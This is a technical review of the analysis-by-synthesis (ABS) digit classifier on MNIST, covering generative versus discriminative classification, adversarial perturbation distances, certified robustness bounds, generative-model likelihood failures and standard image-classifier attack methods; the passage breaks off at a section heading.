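# Do analysis-by-synthesis models see digits as people do? The evidence from minimal adversarial perturbations and controversial stimuli

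## Digit classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the test of ambiguity

Analysis by synthesis is an approach to recognition in which a system identifies an input by finding the causes that would best reproduce it. Given a handwritten digit, the system estimates how well each digit from 0 to 9 could have produced the image and answers with the best match. In 2018, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, built a digit classifier called ABS on this principle. Most image classifiers will change their answer when someone alters an image very slightly, even though the altered image usually looks the same to people. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reported that most of the smallest changes that fool ABS push the digit towards the point where a person would also hesitate between two readings. If this is right, ABS's boundary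 between a 4 and a 9 is roughly where people would put it.

### MNIST and two kinds of classifier

The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its makers remixed older collections from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which contained digits written by census employees and high-school students. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and most are at one end of that range or the other. Many researchers consider classifying these digits too easy to be interesting. In tests by Schott and colleagues, an ordinary neural network labelled 99.1% of the test digits correctly, and even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, got 96.9% right.

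That ordinary network is a discriminative classifier, which learns p(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label *y* given an image *x*. Such a model has to learn only what separates the classes. If a flat stroke along the top were enough to tell every 7 in the training set from every 1, the model could rely on the stroke and ignore the rest of the digit.

A generative classifier takes the opposite route. For each digit it learns p(x|y), the probability that someone writing a *y* would produce this particular image. Bayes' rule then turns those ten numbers into an answer:

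$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Here p(y) is how common the digit is, and p(x) is the same for all ten candidates, so p(x) doesn't affect the choice. Since the ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, the classifier in effect picks the digit under which the image is most likely. When p(x|y) is tiny for all ten digits, as it should be for random noise, this is a reason for low confidence in any label. A discriminative classifier has no comparable quantity, and Schott and colleagues could easily construct unrecognisable images that standard networks labelled as digits with high confidence.

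Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, a review by scientists from both camps, found that researchers use "generative" and "discriminative" in different senses. Some mean the information that a model captures, and others mean the way it computes. A network that runs strictly from input to output can in principle carry out inference on a generative model, and a discriminative network can contain feedback loops. For digit classifiers, it is simplest to define the terms by the information captured. A generative classifier has learned what the images of each class look like, and a discriminative one has learned how to tell the classes apart.

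### Adversarial perturbations and three distances

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an image in order to alter a classifier's answer. Many of these changes are barely visible to people, yet can switch a deep network's answer to almost any label the attacker chooses. To compare models, researchers commonly measure the size of a change using three distances. The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel.

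If an attacker brightens 25 pixels by 0.3 each, L0 is 25, L-infinity is 0.3, and L2 is the square root of 25 × 0.09, which is 1.5. The table compares this change with three others.

| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels, by 0.3 each | 25 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 pixels, from black to white | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels, by 0.05 each | 784 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| All 784 pixels, by 0.3 each | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

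Two stray white dots and a faint haze over the whole picture have almost the same L2 size but look very different, so the choice of distance matters. When Schott and colleagues measure a model's accuracy under attack, they allow changes up to 12 in L0, 1.5 in L2 and 0.3 in L-infinity. The 25-pixel change is exactly at the L2 and L-infinity limits and about twice the L0 limit. None of the three distances measures how different two images look to people. Sliding a digit one pixel to the left is a large change by all three, but most people would not notice it.

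### Where the model switches and where people switch

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change, under a chosen distance, that alters a model's answer. Writing f(x) for the answer to image *x* and δ for the change, it is

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$$

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images at which it switches from one answer to another. A minimal perturbation changes an image just enough to reach that boundary, where the model is borderline between, say, 4 and 9.

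People have decision boundaries too. If the gap at the top of an open-topped 4 is gradually closed, readers will at some point begin to disagree about whether it is a 4 or a 9, and a single reader may waver. If the model's boundary near this 4 lies where people's does, the minimally perturbed image should look ambiguous between the same two digits. This is the central idea behind the claim for ABS, and it lets anyone test the model's boundary by looking at the image.

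A model can fail the test in several ways. The altered image may still be clearly a 4, as happens with standard networks, whose decision boundaries lie far too close to ordinary digits. It may already be clearly a 9, which means the model switched too late. Or it may look like a 4 with dirt on it, perhaps hard to read but nothing like a 9. This last case is easy to mistake for success because people may find the image difficult, but to be ambiguous in the required sense it must resemble both a 4 and a 9.

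Nobody can search all possible changes to an image, so researchers run attacks, which are procedures that search for small changes that alter the classifier's decision. As Schott and colleagues acknowledge, an attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation. A better attack might find a smaller change, which might look quite different.

They include the ambiguity test in their definition of success. MNIST would count as "solved" once a model reaches at least 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples are meaningful to people, in the sense that they "start looking like samples that could belong to either class". Both conditions are necessary, since a program that answers 3 to every image can't be fooled but is useless. The definition doesn't specify who should judge the images, how, or what share of the adversarial examples must pass.

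### Why accuracy cannot settle it

The standard test images do little to distinguish between models, because so many models already classify them almost perfectly. Two models that each get 99% of the 10,000 test images right can disagree on at most 200 of them. ABS scored 99.0% and the ordinary network 99.1%, a gap of about ten images. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2 to the power 784 possible images, a number with 237 digits. The test set covers a tiny fraction of the possible images, and on those images nearly every competent model agrees with people.

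The more accurate of two models is not necessarily the more human-like. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) illustrates this with photographs of animals. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to separate pets from wild animals by the traces that each type of camera leaves. It would score very well on new photographs from the same sources, perhaps better than one that relies on the animals' appearance, but it would have nothing in common with human recognition. Finding out which model is more human-like requires testing both on images unlike the ones they trained on and comparing their answers with people's. Minimal perturbations are one source of such images.

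### Size, meaning and prediction

Discussions of ABS and its rivals often treat three claims as one, though each needs separate evidence. The first is that it takes a large change to an image to fool the model. The second is that this change looks to people like a step towards a different digit. The third, and strongest, is that the model matches people's answers and their uncertainty across a wide range of images.

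A classifier can be hard to fool with small perturbations even if the larger ones that do fool it make little sense to people. The best-known robust digit classifier when ABS appeared was the Madry model, a product of adversarial training, in which a network trains on perturbed images made to fool it. In the examples that Schott and colleagues printed, the changes needed to fool this model are clearly visible, but they judged that the changes made little sense as digits. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification works nearly as well against small L-infinity changes, and it requires no grasp of what a digit looks like. The rounding removes most of the perturbation because a shift of 0.3 cannot carry a fully black or fully white pixel past the midpoint.

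A bigger distance is also not always better. Some 4s are only a few pixels away from being a 9. If those pixels change and people now read a 9, a model that still answers 4 is wrong, even though it would get credit for resisting the change. Researchers call such an image an invariance adversarial example. The right distance for an image is how far it is from the point where people start to read a different digit.

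A model can pass the ambiguity test and still fail to predict how people classify other images. Minimal perturbations start from ordinary digits and stop at the nearest part of the model's decision boundary, so they leave most of image space unexplored. Even if every one of them looked ambiguous to people, the model could still confidently classify as 7s scribbles that people cannot read. Controversial stimuli, images made so that two models confidently give different answers, can reach those unexplored regions. Conversely, a model that predicted people's answers for every image would have the same boundaries as people, so its minimal perturbations would look ambiguous to them.

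### Analysis by synthesis as a theory of perception

The idea that Schott's group applied to digits came from speech research and is much older than modern neural networks. Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens set it out at the end of the 1950s. In the version they proposed in *Speech recognition* (1962), the analyser generates sound patterns internally until it finds the best match with the incoming signal. The method was meant to handle slurred speech. When people talk fast, the tongue and lips may skip some movements, so a listener cannot just cut the sound into pieces and look each one up. In the procedure Halle describes in *Speech Sounds and Sequences*, a rough preliminary analysis first rules out most candidate sequences of phonemes (the basic sound units of a language). The rules a speaker would use to produce speech then generate the sound of each remaining candidate, and a comparator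 measures the fit of each to find the best one. Halle credits Donald MacKay with a very similar proposal in 1951. Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues (1961), in *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, applied the method to recorded speech, comparing its spectra with spectra synthesised inside the analyser.

In Halle's account, two candidates sometimes fit equally well, as with "balm" and "bomb" in many American accents. The device then prints both, and Halle remarks that a human listener without context would be in the same position. On this theory, an input is ambiguous when two explanations fit it equally well. A generative digit classifier's boundary lies where an image is equally likely under two digits, which is the best theoretical reason to expect its boundary images to look ambiguous to people. That expectation depends on the model assigning high likelihood under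 "4" to the same kinds of images that people would consider likely 4s, and the theory does not guarantee this.

Ulric Neisser (1967), in the textbook *Cognitive Psychology*, extended the idea to vision and memory, arguing that seeing and remembering are constructive, as hearing is. The book caused a stir, but according to Bever and Poeppel (2010), in *Analysis by Synthesis*, it led to little further development of the theory. By the mid-1970s Neisser, in *Perceiving, Anticipating, and Imagining*, still held that perception is constructive but conceded that this left the basic question open: "how do we know just what to construct?" Yuille and Kersten (2006), in *Vision as Bayesian inference*, offered an answer. Simple cues such as edges and bars suggest a few hypotheses, and detailed models of objects are then used to check each one against the image. In their example, the cues suggest an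 E, an F or a set of parallel bars, and the F is chosen because it accounts for almost all the features present. They also warn that vision algorithms that work on artificial stimuli almost never carry over to natural images, which applies to work on MNIST too.

The rival view is that recognition is mostly feedforward, with signals passing once from the eye through successive stages of the brain and little or no checking back. Its best evidence is speed. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and had people decide whether each contained an animal. Electrical activity at the front of the head differed between animal and non-animal pictures from about 150 milliseconds after the flash, which leaves little time to synthesise and compare. Yuille and Kersten reply that when the first cues are strong enough, the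 percept can form before any checking begins. Peters and colleagues present both readings and leave the question open. Fast recognition typically involves clear, high-contrast pictures, for which both theories make similar predictions. Harder pictures take longer, as repeated checking would suggest, but discriminative networks with feedback loops can also reproduce some of that slowing.

The ambiguity test cannot show which of these theories of the brain is right, because it only compares where people and models switch answers. A purely feedforward network would pass if its decision boundaries matched people's. Analysis by synthesis does give a reason to look for such boundaries in generative models first.

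## How the analysis-by-synthesis classifier works and what theory predicts

ABS consists of ten small generative models, one for each digit. For a given image, it finds the closest match each model can generate, then picks the digit whose match fits best, after a penalty for improbable matches. Schott and colleagues took the idea from the many feedback connections in the visual cortex, whose function is still largely unclear. These connections may serve as a check on the first stages of vision. If those stages mistake a slightly altered image of a cat for a bus, trying to generate the bus should reveal that the image contains no bus features.

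Other groups had already tried generative models as a defence against adversarial perturbations, typically using them to clean up the image before passing it to an ordinary network. Schott and colleagues argue that this fails because many adversarial images already look natural, which leaves little to clean up, and because the final network is as easy to fool as before. ABS classifies the image directly from its generative models using Bayes' rule, without a separate network at the end.

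### One autoencoder per digit

Each of the ten models is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that train together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code *z*. The decoder turns a code back into an image, *G*(*z*). For 4s, the code might capture the slant, the stroke thickness and the width of the gap at the top, though nobody assigns these meanings in advance. The autoencoder for 4s trains only on 4s.

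The code in ABS has eight numbers, a length Schott and colleagues chose by tuning for 99% accuracy. A short code probably helps because it limits the images each decoder can produce. With a few hundred numbers, the decoder for 4s might reproduce a 9 almost perfectly, and a close reproduction would then no longer be evidence that the image is a 4.

Bayes' rule needs p(x|y), the probability of the image under each digit. A decoder defines this probability through a recipe for making images: draw a code at random from a standard normal distribution, decode it, and add a little Gaussian noise to every pixel. The probability of a particular image is then an average over all possible codes, and nobody can compute that average exactly when a neural network does the decoding. Variational autoencoders therefore train on a quantity that is always at or below the true log-probability, the evidence lower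 bound:

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]\;-\;D_{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for image *x*, and p(z) is the standard normal distribution. The bound comes from rewriting the average over all codes as a weighted average over the encoder's codes, then applying Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

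The first term on the right is higher when the codes proposed for *x* decode to something like *x*. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it penalizes codes that are improbable under the standard normal distribution. Without this penalty, the model could freely assign odd-looking images to codes far from the typical ones. Schott and colleagues started training with the second term at ten times its usual weight and reduced it to the usual weight over 50 passes through the data.

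### Search in place of the encoder

A standard variational autoencoder uses its encoder to find the code for a new image. ABS discards its encoders after training because they are neural networks that take the image as input, and an attacker could fool them like any others. A tiny change to a 4 might make the encoder produce a poor code, and the model for 4s would then give the image a low score even though a better code would have reproduced it well.

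Instead, ABS searches each model's code space for the best code. In the published version, the search tries 8,000 random codes for each digit, keeps the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. An earlier draft used 10,000 random codes and 20 steps. The random codes are meant to keep the search from getting stuck at a poor local solution. ABS is very slow because classifying one image means comparing it with 80,000 drawings before gradient descent begins.

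The score that the search maximises is a simplified version of the lower bound. With Gaussian pixel noise of width *s*, the log-probability of an image given a code falls with the squared distance between the image and the drawing. If the spread of the codes is also fixed, the second term reduces to half the squared length of the code, plus a constant. The score for digit *y* is then

$$\ell_y(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{\lVert x-G_y(z)\rVert^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}\right]+C$$

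where *C* collects constants that are the same for all ten digits. Multiplying by −2s² and dropping the constants turns the score into a cost, and ABS answers with the digit that has the lowest one:

$$\text{cost}_y(x)=\min_z\Big[\lVert x-G_y(z)\rVert^2+s^2\lVert z\rVert^2\Big]$$

The loss is the squared L2 distance from the image to the drawing, plus a penalty for an unusual code. The test image enters the calculation only through that distance, so no neural network in ABS takes it as input at test time. Most of what theory can predict about ABS follows from this.

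### Confidence on unrecognisable images

Classifiers normally turn ten scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The result depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose an image of random noise has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under the model for 3s and 10⁻⁶⁰ under every other model. The softmax gives almost 100% for a 3, even though the image is extremely improbable under all ten models.

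People shown the same noise would have no idea which digit it was. Schott and colleagues wanted ABS to behave likewise, so they added a small constant η to every exponentiated score:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\left(e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta\right)}$$

When all the exponentiated scores are tiny compared with η, each of the ten digits gets a probability of about 10%. For ABS, η is 0.000039 and the scaling factor α is 440, which give a median confidence of 0.9. The table shows some cases for an image that might be a 4 or a 9, assuming that the evidence (the exponentiated score) for each of the other eight digits is negligible.

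| Evidence for 4 | Evidence for 9 | Confidence in 4 | Confidence in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80η | 0 | 90% | 1% |
| 80η | 80η | 48% | 48% |
| η | η | 17% | 17% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The middle two rows both lie on the boundary between 4 and 9, so an ordinary softmax would give each digit 50% in both rows. The constant lets ABS distinguish an image that is both a good 4 and a good 9 from one that is a bad version of both. This is close to the distinction between a digit people find ambiguous and one that merely looks dirty.

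The constant alone does not stop a model from being confident about unrecognisable images. Schott and colleagues gave the other models the same modified softmax, with suitable values for each, and then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a model's confidence in a chosen digit passed 90%. This produced unrecognisable images that the ordinary network and the Madry model classified confidently, but it did not do so for ABS. A discriminative network's raw scores can be large even for an unrecognisable image, in which case adding a constant has little effect.

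Since η and α are the same for every digit, they never change which digit ranks highest, so they don't move the decision boundary. They do affect ABS's confidence at that boundary.

### Binary ABS

Binary ABS uses the same ten trained models but changes two things at test time. The first change sets every pixel to black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. As with the simple rounding defence, this removes most small L-infinity changes. It helps less against L2 changes and can make the model more vulnerable to them, because a change of only 0.02 flips a grey pixel at 0.49 from black to white.

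Thresholding alone would have left accuracy slightly below Schott and colleagues' 99% target, so they multiplied each digit's score by its own factor, between 0.96 and 1.06, chosen by its effect on training accuracy. This was a small discriminative adjustment to a generative model, and plain ABS did not need it.

### A radius within which the answer cannot change

Attacks give only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. For ABS, Schott and colleagues also derived a lower bound, a distance within which no L2 perturbation can change the model's answer. They bounded how much worse the correct digit's score can get and how much better any other digit's score can get, then found the perturbation size at which the two bounds meet.

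Suppose ABS classifies an image correctly. Let *z* be the code of the drawing found for the image under its own class, and let *r* be the image's distance from that drawing. Let *d* be the image's distance from the nearest image that another class can generate. An attacker then changes the original image by an L2 distance of ε.

The correct class can always keep its old drawing. By the triangle inequality, the distance to this drawing grows to at most *r* + ε, so the cost for the correct class is at most

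$$(r+\varepsilon)^2+s^2\lVert z\rVert^2$$

For the other class, the distance shrinks to no less than *d* − ε. Its drawing may also need an unusual code, but to be safe the bound charges nothing for that, so its cost is at least

$$(d-\varepsilon)^2$$

The answer cannot change as long as the first number is smaller than the second. Expanding the squares cancels ε² on both sides and leaves

$$\varepsilon<\frac{d^2-r^2-s^2\lVert z\rVert^2}{2(d+r)}$$

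With nine other digits, the guaranteed radius is the smallest of the nine results, or zero if any of them is negative. These steps follow the paper's two bounds in simpler notation. As printed, the paper's first bound adds *C* to a score that already contains it. The extra *C* must be removed because it would not cancel when the two bounds are set equal.

Suppose *r* = 2, *d* = 5 and s²|z|² = 0.5. The last figure is plausible for a pixel noise of 0.25, since the squares of eight standard normal numbers add up to 8 on average. The radius is then (25 − 4 − 0.5) / 14, or about 1.46. Without the charge for the code it would be exactly 1.5, because d² − r² factors into (d − r)(d + r) and the formula collapses to

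$$\varepsilon<\frac{d-r}{2}$$

The guarantee is roughly half the difference between two pixel distances. It is large when only the correct model can reconstruct the image well.

The true minimal perturbation is usually larger than this lower bound. The bound assumes that a single change can move the image directly away from its own drawing and directly towards the other one, which is possible only if the image lies on a straight line between the two. Schott and colleagues note that accounting for this might give a tighter bound.

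### How much the guarantee is worth

Averaged over the MNIST test set, the guaranteed radius is 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. Schott and colleagues repeated the calculation ten times with different random seeds and put the error at 0.005 for each. They cite work by Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko that had reached an average guarantee of 0.48 with a network of similar accuracy. The average guarantee for ABS is still too small to cover switching a single pixel from black to white, which has an L2 size of 1. The perturbations that attacks found for ABS had a median size of 2.3, and the true minimal perturbations must lie between the guarantee and what the attacks found.

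The guarantee also depends on the search finding the best possible code for every digit other than the correct one, which nobody can verify for a neural network decoder. If the decoder for 9s can produce a closer match to the image than the search found, the calculated *d* is too large, and so is the radius. Missing the best code for the correct digit doesn't matter, because the bound holds for any code the correct class might use. The ten repetitions show that the search gives consistent results, but it could miss the same better code each time. The figure of 0.690 is therefore safer to read as an estimate of a lower bound than as a certificate.

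Schott and colleagues also report a median guarantee of 0.06 for L-infinity. That figure deserves less weight.

The appendix derives it from the worst effect that a change to the image can have on the correct digit's score. The printed result is never negative, which can't be right, because leaving the image alone has an effect of zero and many changes lower the score.

### The same radius without any synthesis

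The derivation needs a set of reference images for each digit and a rule that favours the nearest, but the images don't have to be drawn by a neural network. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) proves the same result for classifiers that store example images, called prototypes, and copy the label of the closest one. If *r* is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and *d* the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, no change smaller than (*d* − *r*)/2 can alter the answer. The proof uses only the triangle inequality. A nearest-neighbour classifier is the special case in which every training image is a prototype, so it has this guarantee too.

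Voráček and Hein trained the prototypes of such a classifier to make the guaranteed radii large. Their model, which classifies images without generating anything, obtained better L2 guarantees on MNIST than neural networks had.

Gaussian KDE, a simple generative classifier, comes out much the same. It places a small Gaussian bump of width *h* on each training image and takes the average height of the bumps for a digit as p(x|y). Let *r* and *d* now be the distances to the nearest training images of the correct digit and of any other digit, with *N* training images of the correct digit. The average for the correct digit is at least the height of its nearest bump divided by *N*, and the average for another digit is at most the height of its own nearest bump. The same algebra then gives

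$$\varepsilon<\frac{d^2-r^2-2h^2\ln N}{2(d+r)}$$

This is the ABS formula, except that a different small correction replaces s²|z|². With about 6,000 training images per digit, a bump width of 0.2 and the same distances as before, the radius is 1.45, compared with 1.46 in the ABS example.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, studied prototype classifiers that first pass the image through a neural network and then compare distances in the network's output. The guarantee then holds only for the output, because an ordinary network can amplify a tiny change in the image into a huge one. When they attacked such models on MNIST with L-infinity changes of up to 0.20, the accuracy of the ordinary versions essentially collapsed. With training that limited the amplification, the best combination kept an accuracy of about 53%. Neither ABS,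 which leaves out its encoders, nor a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no encoder, has this problem.

Synthesis improves accuracy. ABS beats nearest neighbour by about two percentage points on the test digits, presumably because a decoder can draw 4s that fall between those in the training set. But ABS's resistance to small changes in an image, as far as theory can explain it, comes from comparing images by pixel distance.

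### Why the boundary images should look like blends

The guarantee covers only the size of a perturbation. The perturbed image's appearance depends on the direction of the change, and pixel distance affects this too.

Consider the simplest case, with one reference image for each of two digits: *a* for the 4 and *b* for the 9. The images equally far from both form a flat surface halfway between them. The shortest way to reach it from any starting image *x* is to move parallel to the line from *a* to *b*:

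$$x+t\,(b-a),\qquad t\,\lVert b-a\rVert=\frac{d^2-r^2}{2\,\lVert b-a\rVert}$$

The minimal perturbation therefore adds a faint copy of the 9 and subtracts a faint copy of the 4, which brightens the pixels where the 9 is brighter and darkens those where the 4 is brighter. If the two references differ mainly in the stroke that closes the top, the perturbation consists mainly of that stroke, and the perturbed image should look partway between a 4 and a 9. The classifier does not have to represent strokes or gaps for this to happen.

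This suggests that adversarial images for nearest-neighbour and Gaussian KDE classifiers should also blend digits, and some evidence supports this. Schott and colleagues observed that some adversarial images for their nearest-neighbour classifier interpolate between two digits, "almost by design". Khan and colleagues cite a similar finding by Sascha Saralajew and co-workers for models that learn prototypes. The images that fooled these models, which had no adversarial training, looked like meaningful interpolations towards the other class.

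However, a blend in pixels is not always ambiguous to people. It depends on how well the two digits line up. Averaging an upright 7 with a 1 that leans the other way gives a double exposure, in which a reader might see both digits or a scribble. ABS may have an advantage over nearest neighbour here, because its decoder for 9s can draw a 9 with a similar slant and thickness to the particular 4, while nearest neighbour can only use the 9s in the training set. A matched 9 should blend more naturally, so we can expect better-looking boundary images from ABS, but we can't tell from the theory whether people would notice the difference.

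An image on the boundary also need not be close to either digit. In the example with *r* = 2 and *d* = 5, ignoring the penalty on the code, the worst-case change of 1.5 leaves the image 3.5 away from both drawings. The original was only 2 away from its own drawing, so both models fit the altered image worse than the correct model fitted the original. Experiments are needed to find out whether people see an image at that distance as a convincing 4-or-9 or as a spoiled 4.

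If blending comes from pixel distance, boundary images that resemble two digits are weak evidence that synthesis makes a model human-like. A fair test would compare ABS with classifiers that use pixel distance and no synthesis. When Golan and colleagues later collected human ratings of images on which models disagreed, Gaussian KDE predicted the ratings better than most of the models they tested.

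### High likelihoods for the wrong images

Voráček and Hein, as well as Khan and colleagues, point out that pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see as similar. Generative classifiers have a further weakness, because the confidence rule in ABS relies on strange images having low likelihoods, and in many generative models they don't.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The model gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits, which it had never seen, than to new pictures of clothing. Digits scored 1.83 bits per pixel and clothing 2.96, where lower means more likely. Over 784 pixels the gap comes to about 880 bits, so a typical digit is about 2⁸⁸⁰ times as likely under the model as a typical item of clothing. A model trained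 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, likewise gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. Variational autoencoders, the type of model in ABS, did the same on both pairs of datasets.

The effect runs in one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect mostly to contrast. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them, so they fall within the range learned by a model trained on photographs. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour scored highest.

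Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that the most likely images need not be typical ones. If you draw 784 independent standard normal numbers, the most likely outcome is all zeros, yet nearly every draw lies about 28 units away from it. They propose flagging an image if its likelihood is far above or below the usual value for the training data. This caught several of the hard cases. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as particularly likely when the new images are "simpler" than the training data.

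On MNIST, ABS has some protection against giving high scores to images that aren't digits. Because its pixel noise has a fixed width, no image can score higher than one that perfectly matches a decoder's drawing from the most ordinary code. A plain grey square gets a high score only if some decoder can draw one. But the constant η lowers confidence only when likelihoods are low, so if a decoder can draw things that aren't digits, η won't lower the model's confidence on them.

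Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a very good generative model is not always safe from undetected attacks. Their counterexample relies on the fact that, in many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. In 784 dimensions, a ball whose radius is 2% larger has more than five million times the volume. Suppose nearly all examples of class A lie in a thin outer shell, with a small share in the ball inside it. A model that spreads class A evenly over the shell and the ball is almost exactly right, since the ball takes up so little of the volume. But it gives class A far too little probability inside the ball, so it classifies images there as class B. An attacker can therefore take almost any example of class A and move it slightly inwards to have it classified as B. This raises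 the model's likelihood for the image, so checking for low likelihood would not detect the attack.

The counterexample shows that being an accurate generative model is not enough to make a classifier robust. It does not contradict the guarantee for ABS, which comes from how ABS measures fit and depends on the distances *r* and *d* for each image.

Fetaya and colleagues also tested how likelihoods behave between two real images by gradually fading one into another of a different class. On MNIST, likelihood dropped in the middle, as one would hope, and the whole sequence passed the threshold for real images in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more likely than the photographs at either end. All the blends passed the threshold, although it rejected about a fifth of genuine test photographs.

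They blame how much of the image the label explains. The label "4" determines most of a picture's pixels, while the label "cat" leaves the pose, position and background open. A model can be 99.999% sure of its answer when the right class is a million times as likely as each of the others, but this is a difference of only 20 bits in log-likelihood, a tiny fraction of the total for a detailed photograph.

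To check this, they replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale photographs. Their model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods now failed in the same way as on CIFAR-10. They call ABS an existence proof that generative classifiers can be very robust, but note that Schott and colleagues showed it working only on MNIST. Photographic backgrounds would also undermine the pixel distance that ABS relies on. The distance between two digits on black backgrounds comes mainly from differences in their strokes, but with a photograph behind the digit, most of it comes from the background, so the nearest reference image could easily show a different digit.

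## The smallest perturbations that attacks could find

The guarantee for ABS is a lower bound on the size of the minimal perturbation, while attacks give an upper bound. If an attack finds a change of size 3 that turns the model's answer from 4 to 9, the minimal perturbation could still have size 1, because the attack may have missed smaller changes that also work.

A weak search makes any model look more robust than it is. It can also mislead the ambiguity test by returning the wrong images. Suppose that near some 4, the model's boundary passes through an image at distance 1 that still looks like a clean 4, and through another at distance 3 that looks halfway to a 9. An attack that finds only the more distant image makes the model seem human-like when it isn't. Conversely, a weak attack on a human-like model might return a 4 covered in specks when the true minimal perturbation is a short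 stroke that closes the top.

Schott and colleagues therefore ran many attacks on every model and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They took most of the attacks from a Python toolbox introduced in *Foolbox* (2017) and wrote two new ones.

### How the attacks search

Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which measures how fast a model's scores change as each pixel changes. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely. The basic iterative method, also known as projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats this in many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The momentum iterative method also carries over some of the previous steps' direction. DeepFool treats the nearby boundary between classes as flat and moves the image toward the closest point on it.

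For models with no usable formula for the gradient, Schott and colleagues estimated it by slightly changing one pixel at a time and recording how the scores changed. This takes a lot of computation because an image has 784 pixels. With its full search, ABS would have to make over 60 million drawings for a single estimate. They also used transfer attacks, in which they computed a perturbation that fools a substitute model, then scaled it to the smallest size that also fooled the target.

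The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), uses only the model's final answer, so it can still work on a model whose gradients are missing or misleading. It starts from an image that is far from the original and that the model already misclassifies. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the original while keeping the image misclassified.

Schott and colleagues designed the Pointwise Attack to change as few pixels as possible. It adds black and white dots to the image until the model misclassifies it, then goes through the altered pixels one at a time and restores each one if the model would still misclassify the image. The attack stops when it can't restore any more. Restoring any one of the remaining pixels would undo the attack, but a completely different set of altered pixels might have been smaller.

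Their Latent Descent attack exploits the structure of ABS. At each step it finds the most likely wrong digit *c* and moves the image 1% of the way towards that digit's drawing:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;0.99\,x+0.01\,G_c(z)$$

When the classification changes, a binary search within the last step finds an image closer to the point where it changed. A second binary search, between that image and the original, then makes the perturbation as small as possible.

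For the models that round pixels to black or white, Schott and colleagues shrank every successful perturbation by setting each pixel either back to its original value or exactly to the threshold of 0.5. This doesn't change the rounded image, so the model's answer stays the same. Without this step, these models would have looked more robust than they are.

### From many attacks to one number

The table shows how this works for five images and three attacks, with invented L2 distances.

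| Image | Estimated gradients | Boundary Attack | Latent Descent | Smallest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (already misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| C | failed | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| D | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| E | failed | failed | failed | ∞ |

An image that the model misclassifies before any attack counts as 0, and one that every attack fails on counts as infinity. The five results in order are 0, 1.9, 2.3, 2.5 and ∞, so the median is 2.3. The mean would be infinite because of image E alone. The separate medians for the three attacks are 3.4, 2.6 and 2.5, all larger than 2.3, because different attacks find the smallest perturbations for different images.

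The median is also the perturbation size at which the model's accuracy falls to about half. The other common measure is accuracy when perturbations are limited to a fixed size. With a limit of 1.5, the model in the example still classifies four of its five images correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. With a limit of 2, its accuracy is 60%.

### Six models under attack

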